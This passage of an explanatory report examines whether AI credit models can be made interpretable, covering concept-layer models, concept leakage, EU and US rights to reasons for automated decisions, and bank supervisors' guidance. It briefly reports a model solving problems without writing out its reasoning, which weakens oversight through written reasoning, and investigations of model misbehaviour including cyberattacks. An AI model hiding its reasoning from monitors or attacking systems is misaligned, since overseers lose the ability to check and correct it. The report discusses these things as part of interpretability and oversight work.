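People can name an unnamed concept later by looking at the texts that activate it, as they do with sparse autoencoder features. But unnamed concepts lack the main advantage of the concept layer, which is that the names exist before training.

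### Does readability cost capability?

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer hurts performance by training small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. They tested both ordinary next-token models and models that fill in blanks. They concluded that the layer makes a small, fixed change to how fast a model improves with more computation, so the penalty doesn't grow with size. One reason is that the layer takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling.

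Larger models also scored better on all four of the study's measures of interpretability. Training directly rewarded three of these, so their improvement isn't surprising. The fourth is more informative because no term in the loss rewarded it. For this measure, an AI judge rates how well the words that a concept promotes match its name. The rating rose with scale and reached 3.77 out of 5 in Steerling.

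The fitted curves predicted the full-size model's loss only moderately well. They predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, a noticeable gap for such forecasts.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size. The averages for the base models cover seven tests. Those for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions cover six, not all of which are among the seven.

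| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

As a base model, Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other six models. After instruction tuning, it scores about 26% below the average of the other five. By Guide Labs' estimate, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which could explain much of the gap. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to interpretability, such as blanking out too much of the text late in training, which lowered some scores until a further round of training restored them. The company didn't train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

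### When a concept's name is wrong

A concept's exact contribution to a prediction is a poor explanation if the concept's name doesn't describe what it represents in the model. For example, a concept called "stable job" could also carry information about the applicant's postcode. The calculated effect of "stable job" on the refusal would be correct, but the reader would still get the wrong reason for it.

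Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the model's version of the concept, $\hat{C}$, reveals more about the decision Y than the true concept C does. Good accuracy at predicting the concept doesn't rule this out, since a model can estimate job stability well and add the postcode on top.

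In one test for leakage, researchers shuffle the concept labels at random before training, so that they carry no information about the examples. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then fail. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran this test on image classifiers. Two designs became about as accurate as guessing, but another, LF-CBM, stayed almost as accurate as with the correct labels, so it must have been passing information through its concepts regardless of their names.

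*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a small study of pain in sheep, gives an example of leakage in an explanation. Its model described six of eleven noses as an "extended V" when the correct label for all six was "shallow U". In each case, the wrong description contributed substantially to the model's prediction that the sheep was free of pain. The model had learned some useful visual cue but attached it to the wrong name, partly because the training data had so few examples of severe cases.

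These experiments used image models, so they don't show how much Steerling leaks. Guide Labs took precautions against this, including giving the model the correct labels in place of its own estimates for part of the training. Steerling's concepts include 38 for references to demographic groups, which a bank could monitor in lending decisions. But low scores on all 38 wouldn't prove that the model ignored race, because information about race could be encoded in a concept with an unrelated name or in an unnamed one.

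### What happens before the last step

Even if the names are accurate and "financial hardship" contributed most to a refusal, the bank still doesn't know why the model applied that concept to the applicant. The model may have inferred hardship from the applicant's debts or from their postcode. That inference happened in the dense transformer below the concept layer, and this transformer is about as hard to read as any other.

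Madsen and colleagues accept this and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. To connect a concept to the application, the bank would have to blank out or alter parts of the input and see how the concept's activation changes. This is the same method as the postcode test, but a named concept gives the bank something more specific to measure than the final decision.

In the weight-sparse models, by contrast, the quotation-mark circuit runs from the input token to the output with no unexplained step. But the task is trivial, and an equally complete circuit for a loan decision might be far too big to read.

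If concepts drive a model's behaviour, changing them should change what it does. Basu and colleagues tested this on Steerling with medical messages, some of which described emergencies. Among 132 emergencies written by a doctor, the model recognised 47 and missed 85. The most successful fixed setting they tried turned off the 20 concepts most relevant to each type of emergency. It corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, so choosing the relevant concepts brought no detectable benefit.

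The study dates from March 2026 and may have used an earlier version of the model than the one in Guide Labs' August paper. Madsen and colleagues themselves found that about a third of concepts never activated, however strongly they pushed the model towards them, because training had never included such a push. They then added short phases of training that taught the model to respond. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the intended concept in the model's text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the quality of the text rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this training, asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality, so the concept was weaker than with pushing but the text was much better.

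A bank shouldn't assume that it can fix a bad decision by reducing the influence of the concept that an explanation identifies as the cause. This correction can fail even when the explanation is true, because a model may make a mistake for several reasons at once.

### Can an existing model be converted?

Both groups trained their readable models from scratch. A bank that already uses a dense model would want to know whether fine-tuning could make that model as readable.

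Gao and colleagues tried leaving the dense model unchanged and training a weight-sparse companion for it. Before every attention and MLP step, small networks called "bridges" translate the dense model's vectors into the sparse model's and back. One part of the loss penalises translation errors. Another penalises any difference between the dense model's normal output and the output of a computation that starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

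The researchers then changed the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They suggest building companions for narrow but important uses of a large model, which would need less computation than covering everything the model can do. Loan decisions might be one such use, but a bank would have to show that the companion reaches its answers the same way as the model it stands in for.

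Madsen and colleagues say that adding concept layers through fine-tuning can meet their requirements only with weaker guarantees, because fine-tuning has to reorganise representations that have already formed. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's computation in place. A concept layer added at that stage could end up only labelling the existing computation.

Fine-tuning is more promising for the narrower purpose of making deletion tests more meaningful. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this by fine-tuning models on text with words masked out. The test results apply only to the fine-tuned model, so the bank would have to use that model to make its decisions.

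Later retraining can also weaken a readable design. Guide Labs kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses when it fine-tuned Steerling to follow instructions, but the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts still rose from 1.55 to 2.86. The other measures held steady or improved slightly. If a bank fine-tuned the model on its own loan records with only the ordinary loss, the training would not specifically preserve the concepts' meanings, so the bank would have to test them again.

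Steerling is also small by current standards. Training it took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The leading AI companies don't publish this figure for their newest models, but Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which is 500 times as many. Madsen and colleagues believe that a readable frontier model is feasible. They estimate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of such a model, which would leave the rest unexplained by that layer.

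## What are people affected by a model's decision told, and does it help them?

People affected by a model's decision often have a legal right to reasons, but these don't always help them. A refused loan applicant sees only the bank's letter, not the model's circuits or concept activations. Laws in the EU and the United States set a minimum for what that letter must explain. But in a British experiment with nearly 9,000 people, those who got fuller explanations of a credit algorithm were worse at noticing that it had wrongly refused someone.

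### CK and the €10 phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

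An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. When she challenged this decision, the next court noticed that the information the agency had given her, including her score, indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

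That court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it produced with the same formula in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU instead held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because few people could understand either. The court added that a company must explain its processing even when it is complex. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test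 as whether the person can understand which of their data the company used and how.

A bank using a language model would therefore fail the test if it printed out the weights or replied that nobody understands them. It would have to find out what the model did with the applicant's data in some other way, such as by altering the form and running the model again. The CJEU similarly suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, but it may not always be enough, because the CJEU said only that the national court "could" accept one.

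The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful as well as clear. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described to CK, the agency would have to explain the difference. CK had reason to be suspicious because a good score and a refusal contradict each other. But an applicant who was refused because of their postcode and told "your debts are too high" would see no contradiction.

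The CJEU ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret of the company or a third party, and the court held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling matters for banks that rent their models, because the secrets would often belong to the supplier.

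### Three European rights

A refused applicant in the EU might rely on the GDPR, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive or the AI Act. The three laws cover different decisions and require slightly different explanations.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
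| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

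The word "solely" in the GDPR leaves unclear whether its rules on automated decisions still apply when a loan officer approves the model's answer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the Consumer Credit Directive mostly avoids this question, because its rules apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing. A bank therefore can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on each refusal. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

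Górski also describes earlier disagreement about how specific an explanation has to be. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights that a system gave to different factors across all cases. An applicant given this global explanation might learn that income usually matters most, even though their own refusal depended on something else. The CJEU later required more, recognising a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism.

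### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The position under the AI Act is harder to work out because the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates, according to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

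On its face, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because the article is in Chapter IX and the amendments didn't change it. But it covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which classifies listed systems as high-risk, has been postponed. The most natural reading is that Article 86 is in force but has no systems to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right already applies because Annex III itself identifies the systems. The wording doesn't clearly exclude this, though it would mean treating a system as high-risk before the rule that classifies it takes effect.

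Some people may have to wait beyond December 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The Act also does not list Article 86 among the duties for which it sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so penalties for ignoring it depend on national rules.

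Article 86 may never matter much for loans. It applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive. This seems right for most of what an applicant would want to know, but "to the extent" leaves some room for disagreement, because Article 86 specifically mentions the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. The article will probably be more useful in areas such as recruitment, which have no equivalent of the credit directive.

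### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used language models. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not specific enough. The duty applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision.

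The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also describes how a lender with a points-based scoring system can choose them. For each factor i, the lender compares the applicant's points $s_i$ with the average $\bar{s}_i$ among applicants who only just passed:

$$\text{gap}_i = \bar{s}_i - s_i$$

The reasons given are the factors on which the refused applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who just passed. If those who just passed averaged 35 points for length of employment and 40 for debts, and the refused applicant got 10 and 30, the gaps are 25 and 10, so the letter would list length of employment first.

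A language model doesn't assign points, so the bank would have to use something like a feature attribution instead. Because attribution methods can give different results for the same prediction, two banks using the same model could in good faith send the same applicant different reasons.

In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that an algorithm's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that they can't just tick the closest item on Regulation B's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, and lenders and applicants no longer have its statement of how the regulation applies to models that are hard to explain. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, so a lender that can't identify them still has a legal problem.

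Some states are adding their own rules on automated decisions. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lenders there will have to comply with it as well as with the federal notice rules.

### Five ways to write the letter

These laws give the bank some choice in how it explains a decision. Suppose it approves loans when the probability is at least 50%. In the earlier test on the refused application, changing the postcode raised the probability of approval from 12% to 70%, while halving the debts made almost no difference. Suppose also that changing the time in the job from eight months to two years raises the probability from 12% to 60%. The bank could give any of the following explanations.

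| Form | What the applicant reads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | "Length of employment." | How long would have been enough, and the postcode |
| Ranked factors | "The main factors were your postcode, your time in your job and your debts, in that order." | What would have changed the decision |
| Counterfactual statement | "We would have approved this application if you had been in your job for two years." | The postcode, and whether the same will be true after the bank updates its model |
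| Cited source | "Section 4 of our lending policy asks for 12 months in the current job. Your form states eight." | Whether that policy affected the model's answer |
| Notice about the system's role | "An AI system assessed your application, and a member of staff confirmed the result." | Any reason for the refusal |

All five statements could be true of the same refusal. The counterfactual is the most useful for someone who plans to apply again, but the bank can choose which of several true counterfactuals to report, which lets it avoid awkward factors such as the postcode. An applicant told only about the job requirement would have no reason to suspect that the postcode mattered more. Someone who wants to contest the refusal needs to know about the postcode, even though they can't reasonably be expected to move house.

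Under the CJEU's test, the bank would have to disclose that it used the postcode, because the applicant must be able to understand which of their data it used. Regulation B leads to a similar result, since a lender can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant would find it strange. A letter of about three sentences would meet both needs if it gave the ranked factors and a counterfactual for each of the first two.

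The cited source may be the weakest evidence of what happened, even though it looks the most authoritative. Software can find a policy that supports a refusal after the model has refused for another reason. A removal test like ContextCite's could show whether the policy affected the answer. In the notice about the system's role, the important detail is what the member of staff did, because someone who confirms every result in ten seconds adds very little to the decision.

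### Fuller explanations, worse judgements

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation in *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator. They built a simple decision tree from real credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They showed 8,860 UK adults the same five invented applicants and the algorithm's decision on each. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

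The researchers showed every participant each applicant's details and randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from, and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. The second listed only the factors that the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

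Two of the five decisions were correct. In the third, the algorithm used data that wrongly showed a debt collector had pursued the applicant. In the fourth, it used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the last, it left out the applicant's income of £280,000. The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly with the first type of explanation, and the change in percentage points with the others.

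| Decision | Available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made people slightly better at judging decisions based on wrong data, but much more likely to accept refusals based on bad logic. Only 31% of people shown the exact rule challenged the refusal of the applicant who earned £280,000, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The explanations had no significant effect on how people judged the two correct decisions, so they hadn't simply made people more trusting in general.

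Participants who saw the factors were also much better at naming the most important one, so the explanations did improve their understanding. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it, rather than whether the rule makes sense. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't design the experiment to test it, but the effect of adding the rule fits it well. They think the small improvement with wrong data occurred because a shorter list makes a mistake easier to spot. They cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which extra information about a model made its mistakes harder to detect.

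People didn't notice that the explanations were making them worse at the task. Between 76% and 78% of those who saw the algorithm's logic felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw only the available data. The group that saw the rule was the most likely to say it had enough information, but it had the lowest overall score. A bank that chose its letter to customers by asking them which version they preferred could easily pick the one that helped them least.

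The experiment has important limits. Three of the five decisions were wrong, presumably a far higher share than at a real bank, and "wrong" meant that the decision didn't match the researchers' own prediction of missed payments. Every group got an explanation, so the results don't show that explanations are worse than nothing. People might also examine their own refusal more critically than a stranger's. And participants only had to click "challenge", whereas a real applicant has to write to the bank and argue. Still, the explanations were faithful, since they described a simple decision tree whose logic the researchers knew, and faithfulness alone didn't make them useful for finding mistakes.

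### When a language model writes the explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

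In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the group reading explanations was faster. But people trusted the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem, but did not make people significantly more accurate than those using a search engine.

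This matters for the loan officers who review a model's decisions. Suppose the model is right in a share q of cases, and explanations make officers more likely to accept its decision, by a when it is right and by b when it is wrong. If the only choices are to approve or refuse, the share of correct final decisions changes by

$$\Delta = q\,a - (1-q)\,b$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, and explanations make officers 10 percentage points more likely to follow it both when it is right and when it is wrong, officers' overall accuracy rises by 8 points. But officers would catch fewer of the model's mistakes, and people whom it wrongly refused would be worse off than before. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy would probably conclude that the explanations work. To find out whether they lead to appropriate reliance, the bank has to measure separately how often officers follow the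 model when it is right and when it is wrong, which requires cases where the bank knows that the model is wrong.

Both experiments used factual questions and models that are now old. A source can settle a factual question, but few documents can show whether a particular applicant would have repaid a loan. Cited sources may therefore protect loan officers less than they protected the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

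### Do people need justification instead?

Górski argues that letters to consumers should justify a decision rather than describe how the model works. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge might reach a decision partly through intuition or mood, but the parties expect the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects the two, not an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Górski thinks a refused borrower should likewise get the facts of the application, the legal and contractual rules, and a chain of reasoning they can dispute.

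Górski thinks feature attributions and similar methods serve developers. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts with the influential passages highlighted, and tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the reasoning they were used to. A bank that passes such explanations on to its customers may formally comply with the law while telling them nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". He also argues that a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a credit score, just as a court can't justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert reached that conclusion.

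The postcode example gives this argument some force. "We refused you because of your postcode" is a faithful explanation, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the bank was allowed to do that. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If the bank had to justify its use of the postcode under that rule, it might not be able to. The FCA experiment is also consistent with Górski's view, since people who saw the algorithm's rule apparently didn't question whether it was a good one.

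The main problem with relying on a justification is that someone can write it without knowing what caused the decision. The bank could truthfully say that the applicant's debts are 38% of their income and that its policy allows refusal above 35%. That would justify the refusal under the bank's rules, but the model would keep refusing other people because of their postcodes.

Judges are also bound by the reasons they give, whereas a loan model isn't bound by the letter a bank writes to explain its decision. An appeal court can examine a judge's reasons and overturn the judgment if they don't support it, and the judge has to answer for those reasons in later cases. The CJEU's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" legally prohibits the bank from substituting a different justification. A letter that named only the debts would fail the CJEU's test if the postcode had been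 the deciding factor.

Górski still sees a role for technical explanations at banks. He suggests that a language model could draft a letter justifying the decision from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to limit its mistakes. To avoid misleading applicants, the bank would have to test each reason on altered applications, look for influential facts that the letter omits, and say why the rules allow it to use them.

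## What do supervisors ask for, and how do they treat a retrained model?

Supervisors, the public authorities that check regulated firms, mostly ask banks to show that they understand a model well enough for the way they use it. They rarely demand an explanation of the model's internal computation. When a bank retrains a model, some supervisors expect it to produce much of the evidence of its understanding again.

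Supervisors want to know whether a bank would notice if its model were making thousands of bad decisions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June 2026 US examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

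### A requirement implied by older rules

Several bank supervisors have guidelines on model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six of these guidelines, from five countries, for the Financial Stability Institute. Only a couple mention explainability, but a bank would struggle to follow most of them if it couldn't explain its models.

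The guidelines require banks to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Validators who didn't build the model have to judge whether its design is sound. Once the model is in use, staff should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs make no sense. These requirements are harder to meet for a language model than for a formula with 12 terms, because the logic that the bank is supposed to document lies in billions of weights.

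Banks must also rate each model's risk, and the rating is higher for models that are complex or rest on uncertain assumptions. A higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks, so banks face the strictest demands for explanation on the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic. The stricter demands seem reasonable for a loan model, where the stakes are also high.

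The usual tools for meeting these demands are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of such techniques:

- The explanation may not match how the model actually decided.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider group of customers.
- Nobody has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
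- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The lack of an accepted measure is probably the most awkward problem for a supervisor. A bank can supply a SHAP chart for every refusal, but the examiner has no agreed way to tell whether the charts are right. The institute's paper suggests that supervisors might require banks to use several explanation methods together. That would help only if the bank reported all the results, because otherwise it could report only the ranking it liked best.

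### Accepting a model that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose letting banks use some complex models that fall short of the explainability standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. A bank could show the better performance by running simpler models on the same cases in a variety of scenarios.

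In return, the bank would accept extra safeguards. It would frequently test whether the model's outputs stay consistent, monitor them in use, and strengthen human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if it found a serious flaw. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow only certain kinds of lending or limit how far the model can lower the requirement.

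The argument for such waivers is that a ban would deprive banks and customers of better predictions. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since simple models often do about as well on credit records. A bank shouldn't qualify if its language model only beats a logistic regression by a fraction of a point, but it might if the model also makes good use of long letters from small businesses.

The safeguards are also better at catching erratic behaviour than bad reasons. A model that refuses everyone from one postcode would pass a repeatability test because it is consistent. Human oversight might catch it, but people in the FCA's experiment often accepted refusals based on a bad rule.

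### The United States and Canada

In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC's Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announces it to the banks the OCC supervises. A footnote excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their general risk management for it.

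For the models it covers, the guidance treats interpretability as one possible form of evidence. Validators have to assess whether a model's design is sound, and the agencies suggest that interpretability measures, or comparison with other models, may sometimes be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The law firm Orrick says in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the new text puts less emphasis on keeping validators separate from developers.

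A language model that can only answer "approve" or "refuse" probably falls outside the guidance, because the exclusion refers to types of model and not to their uses. The bank could still argue that such a model produces a probability, like any credit score, and generates nothing. The OCC partly filled the gap left by the exclusion later in 2026 with its framework for examiners, which covers AI in credit decisions and has components on testing, documentation and suppliers. Regulation B requires the bank to give applicants specific reasons whether or not the guidance covers the model.

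Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) wrote *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all types of AI. When banks asked whether expectations would differ for generative models, OSFI replied that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm.

E-23 addresses explainability at nearly every stage of a model's life. The model's owner considers how much explainability the use requires, and the developers follow a standard that can depend on the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. An independent reviewer evaluates whether the outputs are "appropriately explainable". Before the model goes live, the bank checks that explanations reach the people who need them. The bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate. The institute's proposed waiver is similar, but it also requires the model to perform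 much better than simpler ones.

| | United States (SR 26-2) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Out of scope | In scope |
| Institutions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to size and risk |
| Explanation | One possible way to check a model's design | A level that the bank sets and a reviewer checks |
| Retraining | Validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes | A change to the model's parameters should prompt a review |
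| Supplier models | The same principles, even if the supplier withholds details | The same principles, with no grace period for updates |

Many in the industry would like lighter requirements. Participants at a May 2026 roundtable of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) wanted supervisors to focus on outcomes and to be no stricter with AI than with humans, according to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026). The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that human decisions are also largely unknowable, and that banks can already explain most generative AI decisions about as well as they can explain human ones.

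A model is easier to test than a loan officer, because a bank can change the postcode on an application and run the model again, but it can't make a loan officer forget the first version. But a flaw in the model affects every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only their own cases.

### What the bank can put in the file

A supervisor who asks for evidence will receive several kinds of document, most of which describe the model's overall behaviour or how its developer built it.

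| Document | What it describes | Does it explain a single output? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design, data, assumptions and limitations | No |
| Test results | Errors and behaviour on chosen cases | Only by showing what happened in a tested case |
| Model card or system card | A released model's abilities, risks and test results | Rarely |
| EU model documentation form | Architecture, training, data and computing resources | No |
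| Attribution or counterfactual report | How parts of one application affected the result | Yes, within the method's limits |
| Analysis of internal activity | Features or circuits active in chosen cases | Sometimes, and only partly |

A model card is a summary that a developer publishes with a model. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Both can contain information that a bank needs. For example, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey cites a finding in an Anthropic system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A bank that reads this should place less trust in the model's written reasoning, but the finding doesn't explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

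The documentation form comes from the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it partly makes up for suppliers' secrecy. The form describes what went into a model more than it explains the model's predictions.

Researchers at Barclays want banks to look inside the model as well. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, to financial tasks such as sentiment analysis and bias detection. Their September 2026 version presents it as a way to identify and locate modifications in a model's mechanisms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, describes the approach as immature and "not yet a compliance instrument".

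That verdict seems right for individual loan decisions, given how little sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing helped in the Pando test. Comparing a model before and after retraining is more promising, since OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature that way. Analysts can sometimes explain single actions too. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates specific incidents of misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. But the team works at the company that built the model and has full access to it, while a bank that rents a model does not have such access.

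### When does retraining count as a change?

Requiring a full review after every tiny weight change would be unworkable for a model that updates nightly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidelines don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model.

OSFI lists events that should prompt a review, including new parameters, significant changes in the data, and a breach of the bank's performance limits. When banks asked how they could get approval for a model that is always changing, OSFI answered that each bank should set its own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. This is flexible, but it also lets a bank set a high threshold for its own convenience.

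The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle the criteria beforehand. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

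Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. If the retrained version meets that threshold, the company can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover a version that falls short, or one that also detects tumours.

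The maker commits to the 92% threshold before seeing any results, so it can't lower the threshold afterwards. A bank could adopt the same practice as its own policy. But the test in this example measures only performance, so a retrained version could pass while relying on quite different parts of the image.

The EU's AI Act has a similar idea for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, though the requirements for them apply only from December 2027. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. This is a change that the provider didn't plan in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. For credit systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself,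 so unlike under the FDA's rules, no outside body has to agree to the planned changes. A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

### The one-third threshold

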